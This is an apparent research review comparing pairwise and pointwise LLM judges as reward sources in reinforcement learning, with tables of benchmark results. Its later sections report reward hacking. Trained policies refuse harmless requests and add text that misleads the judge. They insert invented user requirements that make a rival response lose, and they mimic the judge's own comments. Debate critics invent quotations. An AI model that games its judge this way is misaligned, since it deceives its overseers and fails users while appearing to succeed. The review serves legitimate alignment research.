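In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on 10,000 writing prompts and tested it on three benchmarks that score each text alone. The policy averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO with pointwise scores. On the six sections of WritingBench, it gained about 7 points. A pairwise reward can thus produce a large gain on a test that involves no comparison, although the gain could come from extra information, because ArenaRL's judge evaluated the policy's reasoning as well as its answer, while the pointwise judge evaluated only the answer. Shen and colleagues tested their own adaptation of ArenaRL, trained on general prompts. On WritingBench, it beat GRPO by 4 points when training Qwen2.5-7B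 but did no better than GRPO when training Qwen3-8B.

The role-playing study, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, also scored responses individually, on a scale from 0 to 5. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B. The full method adds a reward for variety among the rollouts, so the version without this reward is a fairer comparison with GRPO.

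| Qwen2.5-3B | Speaks in character | General answer quality | Knows the character's background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.04 | 3.11 | 4.20 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 |
| Pairwise, no variety reward | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 |

The pairwise policy scored higher on all three measures, by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Two of the GRPO scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a larger gap. Both kinds of training made the policy better at role-play but worse at answering ordinary questions. The pairwise version also keeps a bonus for short winning responses and excludes tied ones from training, so the two methods differ in more than format.

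In one of the paper's examples, the policy plays the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai, and the user asks what gives people warmth and comfort. The GRPO policy answers in one line about home, friends and poetry. The pairwise policy, trained with the full method, raises a cup to the moon, speaks for about ten lines on wine, friendship and spring, and walks off into the moonlight. The paper presents this as better role-playing, though some users would find it too much.

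The pointwise baselines may also be weaker than they need to be. In the role-playing study, the pointwise judge gave a whole number from 0 to 5, which allows only six possible rewards for eight rollouts. Yang and colleagues asked their judge to write a number from 0 to 10. Neither these two studies nor *MatrixReward* describes using expected scores, which separate many tied responses. Their results show that comparisons beat printed scores, but pointwise judges can provide finer rewards than printed scores.

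### Research reports and travel plans

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They tested the trained models on Deep Research Bench, which normally scores a report alongside a reference report, so a score of 50 means the two are equally good. The last column of the table gives scores from a second judge that was not used in training.

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs | After one epoch, second judge |
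|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.1 | – | 14.1 |
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
| GRPO, a score per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| GDPO, a score per criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| All pairs, win rate | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| One knockout tournament | 42.4 | 50.2 | 38.6 |
| Two tournaments | 51.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| Three tournaments | 52.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 |
| Four tournaments | 46.3 | 55.0 | 43.1 |

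After one epoch, or pass through the training data, comparing all pairs beats the best pointwise baseline by 3.5 points. After two epochs, a pointwise method called GDPO does equally well. GDPO addresses the bunching of scores without any comparisons, by normalising the scores on each criterion within the group before adding them together. A criterion on which all the rollouts score between 8 and 9 can then affect the reward as much as one on which they range from 2 to 9.

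The choice of pointwise method mattered more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise rewards. After two epochs, the pointwise policies scored from 32.1, the same as the untrained model, to 50.7. A study that included only ordinary GRPO would have shown a pairwise lead of 9 to 18 points, but pairwise training had no lead over GDPO.

The highest score was 55.1, from tournaments, repeated eight times, in which the judge sees four reports at a time and picks two. This is 4.38 points above the strongest baseline, GDPO. Yang and colleagues describe the improvement over the strongest baseline as 4.52 points, but that is the lead over the all-pairs reward, which scored slightly lower than GDPO.

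The more serious problem is that this result comes from the best of ten tournament settings, each trained once. The same setting scored lowest of the ten after one epoch, at 41.2. The setting with three knockout tournaments per group did best after one epoch and then lost more than four points, while the setting with four gained almost nine. The ten settings averaged 51.8 after two epochs, about one point above GDPO, and six of them beat it.

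It is also unclear whether tournaments are better than comparing every pair. In *MatrixReward*, Shen and colleagues found the opposite order: their adaptation of the tournament method scored 57.8, and the all-pairs win rate scored 61.8. Rivalry between groups is unlikely to explain the reversal, since the two papers share three authors. The tasks were different, and random variation between training runs may account for part of it.

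ArenaRL reports much larger differences on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate a stronger model's work, then applied reinforcement learning. They measured how often judges preferred the trained model's output to a stronger model's.

| Training | Travel plans, win rate | Research reports, win rate | Research tasks with a valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
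| GRPO, pointwise | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

On research tasks, much of ArenaRL's improvement comes from finishing more reports. The other policies often ran out of context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) before writing one. The win rate covers only valid reports, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on only 17. Counting the missing reports as losses would widen ArenaRL's lead.

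These results do not isolate the effect of the format either, because the pointwise judge again received only the final answer. For example, it had less information it could use to discourage wasteful searches. A pointwise judge that also received the policy's searches and reasoning would be a fairer baseline.

The number of rollouts also had a large effect on ArenaRL. Its win rate on travel plans was 20.8% with two rollouts per prompt, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. Even with two rollouts, it beat the GRPO result in the table, although the difference of 4.4 points is small for a test with 250 prompts.

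### When the same judge trains and marks

*MatrixReward* used the same model to assign every reward in training and every score in the final test. If that model overrates a certain tone, the policy learns the tone in training and then scores higher for it in the test. The pointwise policies were trained with the same judge and could exploit it too, so the problem does not automatically favour the pairwise policies. But a comparative test could still favour them, because it scores responses the way their training did. A policy can even earn high scores by deceiving its judge, as the next section describes.

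Yang and colleagues tested whether the pairwise gain merely reflected the training judge's preferences by having Qwen3-30B rescore the policies from the first epoch. All the scores fell, including the untrained model's, so Qwen3-30B was a stricter judge overall. All four tournament settings still beat every pointwise baseline, and the all-pairs reward kept a 2.0-point lead. The pairwise gain in that epoch was therefore not due solely to the training judge's preferences.

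Other results differed considerably between the two judges. GRPO with a score per criterion was the best pointwise method according to the training judge but the worst of the three in the table according to the second judge. Among the pairwise methods, using three tournaments scored highest with the training judge, while using four scored highest with the second. A developer who relied on the training judge would therefore have missed the second judge's top method in both formats.

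The second judge also comes from the Qwen family and may share some of the first judge's preferences. Yang and colleagues did not use it to score the policies from the second epoch, when GDPO had caught up. They repeated the scoring three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 or less, which shows that the judge scores consistently. However, a repeated training run could still have given quite different results.

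On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the first-epoch policy trained with the all-pairs reward scored 51.7, those trained with tournaments scored between 51.1 and 52.5, and the best pointwise baseline scored 50.6. The order is the same as before, but the pairwise lead is only about a point.

For the role-playing policies, a separate reward model scored longer conversations from 1 to 5. The full pairwise method scored 2.83 against GRPO's 2.65 with a 0.6B model, 2.86 against 2.70 with a 1.5B model and 2.87 against 2.85 with the 3B model. The pairwise method scored higher at all three sizes, but by only 0.02 at the largest.

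ArenaRL's travel and research results are averages of the verdicts of two judges, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max, which also supplied the training rewards. Separate results for Claude would show how much of the gain remains under a judge not used in training, but Zhang and colleagues published only the average.

### People and checkable tests

Zhang and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with people's and found 73.9% agreement. They take this as evidence that the policy did not simply overfit to its judge. The agreement supports the verdicts in general, but a judge could agree with people that often and still overrate the policy it had trained, if it mostly favoured that policy when it disagreed with people. A more direct check would be how often people preferred ArenaRL's output to GRPO's. Shen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and the role-playing study report no human evaluation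 of their policies.

ArenaRL also reports results from the mapping service Amap. On place searches, which have checkable answers, accuracy apparently rose from 75% to 83%. On open-ended planning, the company's main business measure rose from 69% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the baseline as a policy trained with pointwise rewards, so these figures are stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for the pairwise format.

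The best comparison on tests independent of the judge comes from *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It compares 235-billion-parameter policies trained with pointwise and pairwise versions of the same judging system, using the same starting model and training data.

| Test | Pointwise | Pairwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following checkable instructions | 82.7 | 83.0 | +0.3 |
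| IFScale, following many instructions at once | 56.2 | 59.0 | +2.8 |
| EQ-Bench, understanding emotions | 81.6 | 81.2 | −0.4 |
| JudgeMark-v2, judging writing | 49.4 | 54.4 | +5.0 |
| Chinese SimpleQA, short factual questions | 77.2 | 79.1 | +1.9 |
| Average | 69.4 | 71.3 | +1.9 |

A program can check answers on the first two tests, and the factual questions have known answers, so a persuasive style should help little on those three. The pairwise policy leads on all three by an average of 1.7 points. Half of the total gain across the five tests comes from JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well the policy itself judges writing.

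Here too, the judges differed in slightly more than format. The pairwise judge first lists the differences between two responses and then chooses criteria that fit them, which a judge that sees only one response cannot do. Jia and colleagues consider this a central advantage of comparison. They report a single result for each reward, and repeated runs would take a lot of computing, since training one such policy took about five days with 128 graphics processors for the judge alone. None of the five tests measures the quality of open-ended writing, for which developers most need a judge.

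## What happens when a policy is trained hard against each kind of judge?

Policies learn to exploit both kinds of judge. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, how the judge reasoned mattered more than its format. Policies quickly hacked the judges that gave direct verdicts. Policies trained against the best reasoning judges scored well even with the gold-standard judge, but those that scored highest on an outside benchmark did so by writing deceptive responses. Pairwise judging has an additional weakness, because text in one response can change how the judge assesses the other. Few studies have tested whether policies hack pairwise or pointwise judges faster, and their results conflict.

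### Rising reward, falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the basic pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before LLM judges were common. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and used their scores as rewards for training policies. These smaller models were pointwise judges trained on pairs. As policy training went on, the small model's reward kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues used the same design, with gpt-oss-120b in place of the large model.

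The true score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Under reinforcement learning:

true score = d · (α − β · log d)

The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, but β was lower for larger ones, so their peak is later and higher. With α at 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. The score still falls after the peak, and at 2.7 times the peak's distance the policy is back to its starting quality.

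This fall in the true score suggests that the policy has moved towards responses that the judge systematically overrates. If the judge's errors were only normally distributed noise, unrelated to the true score, training would partly optimize for the noise, but the true score would still rise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

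### Policies trained against pointwise judges

Liu and colleagues trained policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. In nearly every set-up, the policy finished with close to the maximum reward from the judge it was trained against, but the gold-standard judge's scores for the same policies varied far more.

| Pointwise judge used in training | Gold-standard judge's score for the policy |
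|---|---|
| No reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Peaks, then collapses |
| No reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | Peaks, then collapses |
| Reasoning learned by GRPO alone, 4B and 8B | Peaks, then collapses |
| Distilled reasoning, 1.7B | Falls, but less severely |
| Distilled reasoning, 8B, low effort | Worse hacking than at medium effort |
| Distilled reasoning, 8B, medium effort | Better, but below high effort on average |
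| Distilled reasoning, 4B and 8B, high effort | Keeps rising to a high level |
| Reasoning without fine-tuning, 4B | Improves only slightly |

Larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed the collapse and gave a higher peak, as Gao and colleagues' curve would predict. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from its starting model. They tested four penalty strengths with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, and the policy hacked the judge every time. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty acts like stopping training early. It limits how far the policy drifts but doesn't improve the true score at a given distance.

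A judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test did not predict whether policies would hack it. The 8B judge that learned its reasoning by GRPO alone agreed with the gold standard about as well as the distilled 4B judge did. Yet policies trained against the 8B judge hacked it, while those trained against the 4B judge kept improving on gold-standard scores.

Distillation may have made the difference by passing the teacher's weaknesses to the small judge. A judge that learns only from scores makes errors of its own, and a policy that exploits them gains nothing with the gold-standard judge. Copying the teacher's reasoning probably leads the small judge to share more of the teacher's errors, so responses that fool it are likely to fool the large judge too. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what they found when they read the responses.

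### High scores through deception

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse harmless requests and to add text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its responses and found the same strategy in all of them.

The judges already had instructions to give very low scores to responses written to manipulate the verdict, because early experiments had produced such responses. Liu and colleagues then added rules against this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

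The policies' gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests the policies found an effective strategy only after long exploration. A run stopped at 500 steps might have looked like a modest success.

This changes how to read the second-to-last row in the table. The gold-standard score falls when a policy hacks a non-reasoning judge, which reveals the hacking, but with a distilled reasoning judge the score can show excellent progress while the policy becomes useless. Reasoning judges did not inevitably lead to this deception, however. The two Qwen policies did not reach the Llama policy's level on the outside benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

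### Policies trained against pairwise judges

The pairwise experiment was much smaller. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against two Qwen3-8B judges, one with reasoning and one without, using win rates as rewards.

The two pairwise judges differed in the same way as the pointwise judges. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked it severely, while the one trained with the reasoning judge did well when the gold-standard judge compared its responses with GPT-4o's. Both judges had the same size and format, so this is good evidence that the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges also holds for pairwise comparison, though the evidence comes from only one policy.

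Liu and colleagues then tested the Llama policies on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark with 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly on programming and mathematics. GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. The benchmark can also apply "style control", a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

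| Model | Creative, style control | Hard, style control | Creative, raw | Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 8.7 |

The pairwise-trained policy appears to match o3, then a leading reasoning model, on hard technical prompts. A much larger model from the same Llama family scores 8.2. The policy's responses were also deceptive, and Liu and colleagues attribute its success to that deception. Training on chat prompts did not make an 8-billion-parameter model that good at programming.

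The two policies are level on creative writing but 47 points apart on hard prompts. The comparison has several problems as evidence that pairwise judges teach stronger deception. The pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the pointwise judge 4 billion, and Liu and colleagues did not publish an Arena-Hard result for the policy trained with their 8B pointwise judge. Arena-Hard is also a pairwise test, so it resembles the training of only one of the policies. Finally, each row describes a single training run.

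Style control lowers the pairwise-trained policy's scores by 8 and 11 points and raises the other policy's by 4 or 5. Length and formatting therefore explain part of the raw gap, but little of it on hard prompts, where it is still 47 points after style control.

### How one response can change the standard for another

A pointwise judge scores each rollout in a separate call, so misleading text about what the user wanted can raise the score of the response that contains it but can't affect the scores of the other rollouts.

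In a pairwise comparison, the same text can also count against the other response. The policy trained by Liu and colleagues learned to add requirements that the user had never made and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 often treated these as part of the request and rejected the other response for not meeting them.

This weakens a protection that pairwise judging seemed to get from requiring a response to beat the one beside it. A response that changes the judge's criterion can win without being better by the user's standard. Showing each pair in both orders would not help, since the added text appears in both.

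The tactic could spread quickly through a policy. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight uses it and wins all seven comparisons, while the others are evenly matched with three wins each. The rollout's advantage is 2.65, the largest possible for a group that size. Once seven of the eight use it, the remaining honest rollout loses every comparison and gets −2.65. A trick that reliably raised pointwise scores would produce the same advantages, so GRPO penalizes honest rollouts equally in both formats, but the pairwise format gives the policy another way to win.

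The evidence for the tactic comes from reading responses and GPT-4.1's explanations, and Liu and colleagues did not count how many wins depended on it. Removing the added text and judging the same pairs again would show how much it contributed. Fixing the criteria before the judge sees either response might block the tactic, but the only rubrics Liu and colleagues tried in policy training were for pointwise judges, and those didn't prevent hacking.

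### What a purely relative reward changes

A pointwise score has a maximum. When every rollout in a group gets exactly 9, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing more from that prompt. If a pairwise judge must name a winner, win rates in a group of eight can never all be equal. The eight rollouts share 28 wins, an average of 3.5 each, and no rollout can win half a comparison. Training therefore keeps pushing the policy towards whatever the judge prefers.

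That follows from arithmetic, but it is only an inference that the continued pressure leads to more hacking. The difference between the formats is also smaller than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used expected scores, which rarely tie exactly, and GRPO turns even a gap between 8.99 and 8.98 into advantages of the usual size.

Win rates also don't measure absolute quality. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons determine the order of responses but not the zero point or scale of their quality. If all eight responses to a prompt get worse by the same amount, their rewards don't change. This too is a mathematical possibility that researchers have not measured in a pairwise run.

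GRPO discards the absolute level of pointwise scores too, so the format makes no difference to the update here, but it does affect what developers can monitor. A falling average score in a pointwise run would be a sign of trouble, but in Liu and colleagues' runs the average climbed towards 9 while the gold-standard score collapsed. A pairwise curve gives no information about quality, because the average win rate is always one half.

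Yang and colleagues add that tournament rewards can't show whether training has converged, because each rollout's opponents change with every sample and every update. Scoring rollouts against a fixed opponent does show a trend, but the trend is only as reliable as the judge making the comparisons.

### Which format do policies hack faster?

The most direct test is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The researchers used the problems' known answers to measure accuracy but not as a reward. When the judge assessed one solution at a time, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell. When the judge chose between two solutions, this reward hacking happened sooner, because the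 judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

This was a side experiment, and mathematics may be a hard case for pairwise comparison. If two solutions are both right or both wrong, a pairwise judge has to choose between them on something other than correctness, such as presentation. A pointwise judge can accept both or reject both. In creative writing, two responses are rarely so clearly equal in quality.

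Evidence from image generation suggests the opposite. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested a reward model that scores one image at a time. When the policy trained directly on the scores, its images drifted towards a dark style that the reward model overrated. Converting the same scores into win rates within each group of images substantially reduced the drift. The same judge scored each image separately in both runs, so the improvement came from the relative reward.

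One possible reason is that win rates limit the influence of an outlier. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven similar ones, its advantage can approach 2.65 when computed from the scores. Ranking the images by score and using their win rates instead gives it an advantage of 1.53. An exploit that occasionally produces an extreme score would therefore have a weaker effect on the policy.

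The two results are compatible because Pref-GRPO changed how scores were converted into rewards, while Kenton and colleagues changed what the judge saw. A relative reward may reduce hacking even if showing the judge two responses increases it. A pairwise judge with win-rate rewards combines both effects, and no published experiment seems to have separated them for text.

### Later tests of size and reasoning

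Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested pointwise judges on school mathematics problems. The judges did not see the correct answers and replied only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was right. The table shows the results for a 0.5B Qwen2.5 policy after 150 steps of GRPO, with both figures measured on problems held out of training.

| Judge | Policy's accuracy, start to end | Answers the judge accepts, start to end |
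|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% to 21% | 59% to 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to fool, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. But judges of similar size from different families varied widely, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how easily a judge is fooled. The flat accuracy under the 7B Qwen judge doesn't prove that the judge failed, because this small policy made no detectable gain even when it was rewarded for correct answers. A 1.5B policy gained 5 points when rewarded for correct answers, and its gain never exceeded 4 points with any of the judges.

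Kenton and colleagues' results support the finding on reasoning. When they stopped their judge from reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. Even with a reasoning judge, the policy learned to insert text written to look like the judge's own comments. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Liu and colleagues saw similar behavior with different models and a different task.

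The closest thing to a replication with pairwise judges seems to contradict them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories. Its gold-standard judge, a 32B Qwen3 model trained on LitBench's Reddit votes, labelled pairs of stories to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies learned by online DPO (direct preference optimisation). For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge chose between them in both orders, and an update made the preferred story more probable relative to the other.

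The reasoning judges matched the gold-standard labels more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the gold-standard judge rated the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge higher. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges then lost an average of 60 points from their peak to the end of the run, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges.

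The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, which had worked much better in a test with a 4B judge than copying a 32B Qwen3 model's reasoning (83% accuracy against 65%). Policies also hacked the judges that Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO alone, so neither study found that reasoning protects a judge that learned to reason without a teacher.

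The gold-standard judge may also have favoured policies trained with non-reasoning judges, since it was itself a non-reasoning Qwen3 model and may share biases with the smaller non-reasoning judges. When a different Qwen model compared the best outputs of both kinds of policy, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold-standard rating began with the same line, which readers would probably not consider good writing.

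Raychev and colleagues also found that larger policies peaked sooner with a reasoning judge. Against a 4B judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference. The newer result comes from one run at each size, but it suggests that a judge might stay useful for fewer steps when the policy is stronger. Raychev and colleagues didn't test pointwise judges, so their study can't show whether judging in pairs made these effects better or worse.

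### Using several judges, or stopping early

Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts, training judges on adversarial examples, and updating prompts and rubrics as the policy changes. They tested none of these in a training run, but others have tried similar ideas, mostly with pointwise judges.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that many wrong answers that fool one judge also fool others, which limits the benefit of combining judges. A Qwen3 policy with limited reasoning was trained on mathematics problems, with its own verdicts as the reward, until it passed 94% of its answers, of which only 20% were correct. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers the policy had learned to produce. Using the panel as the reward did not solve the problem either.

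*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four models, including the policy itself. The reward became smoother, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Averaging several judges can remove errors that only one of them makes, but not a shared tendency to accept whatever sounds plausible.

Limiting how far the policy moves has given mixed results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty prevented excessive hacking of a 1.5B judge on mathematics problems, unlike in Liu and colleagues' tests. Final accuracy was better with a different penalty, which discourages the policy from settling where small parameter changes alter the reward sharply. Training against a weaker judge with that penalty worked as well as training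 against a stronger judge without it.

Developers can also stop training early. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that was trained by arranging responses in a circle and comparing neighbouring ones, as NVIDIA did. Its developers kept the version from step 20 to limit drift, although later versions scored higher with the judge. That version improved on many benchmarks, including a 13-point gain in programming, but got worse on some others. It is hard to know when to stop without an independent measure of quality, which may not exist for tasks that need a judge.

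### Changing the judge during training

A fixed judge gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead revises the reward system every five training steps. A language model reads recent responses and their scores, looks for failures, and proposes several changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores combine. *EvoRS* tests each proposal on the same responses and adopts the one that best corrects the failure without disturbing sound scores. If none is an improvement, it keeps the old system.

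The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play with five reward systems. The hacking columns give the rate of exploitative patterns that they had defined before comparing the methods. The quality columns give the average score from three outside judges.

| Reward system | Hacking, writing | Hacking, role-play | Quality, writing | Quality, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 6.1% | 54.9 | 60.9 |
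| One fixed rubric per task | 13.8% | 7.4% | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric per prompt | 14.7% | 8.5% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Rubrics with added criteria | 11.0% | 9.6% | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Pairwise rubrics | 10.1% | 8.8% | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.3% | 57.0 | 65.7 |

EvoRS is the only method whose trained policy hacked less than the starting model. Its quality gain is large in role-play but only half a point over the next-best method in writing. A new run that kept the final reward system fixed throughout scored 56.3 and 60.6, so most of the benefit came from revising the system during training rather than from the better criteria it ended with.

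The pairwise row uses the system of Jia and colleagues, which writes criteria to fit each pair. In writing tasks it led to less hacking than the fixed rubrics, but in role-play it led to more, so these results don't favour either format. EvoRS scores one response at a time. Its low hacking rate counts only patterns that the researchers had thought of in advance, so it might have missed a new kind of deception.

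Another approach trains the judge and the policy together. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to distinguish the policy's answers from a collection of good ones, while the policy learns to produce answers the judge can't tell apart from that collection. This method matched or beat training with rewards based on checked answers in arithmetic, programming and chemistry. It needed both a capable judge and continued joint training. *ARES* (2026) instead works in stages. It searches for prompts and responses that expose failures, retrains the reward model on them, and then uses that model to train the policy again.

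The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the judge has its own risk, because the policy and the judge may settle into a new form of hacking that is harder to see.

### Giving the judge an opponent's objections

Kenton and colleagues' main experiment used debate. One copy of the policy writes a solution, another writes a critique of it, and the fixed judge reads both before deciding whether the answer is correct. The critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the solver does not win. Both copies learn during training, so the critic can adapt as the solver finds new ways to mislead the judge.

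| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic but declined with the judge alone. This stability matters more than the 45% for tasks without an answer key, because the developer doesn't have to guess when to stop training.

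Like a pairwise comparison, debate gives the judge a second text written to influence its verdict, and the critic learned to exploit this. Without a length limit, critiques grew long and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the judge could not reason, the critic invented quotations and false accusations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy close to the level that the stronger judge had reached with a critique alone.
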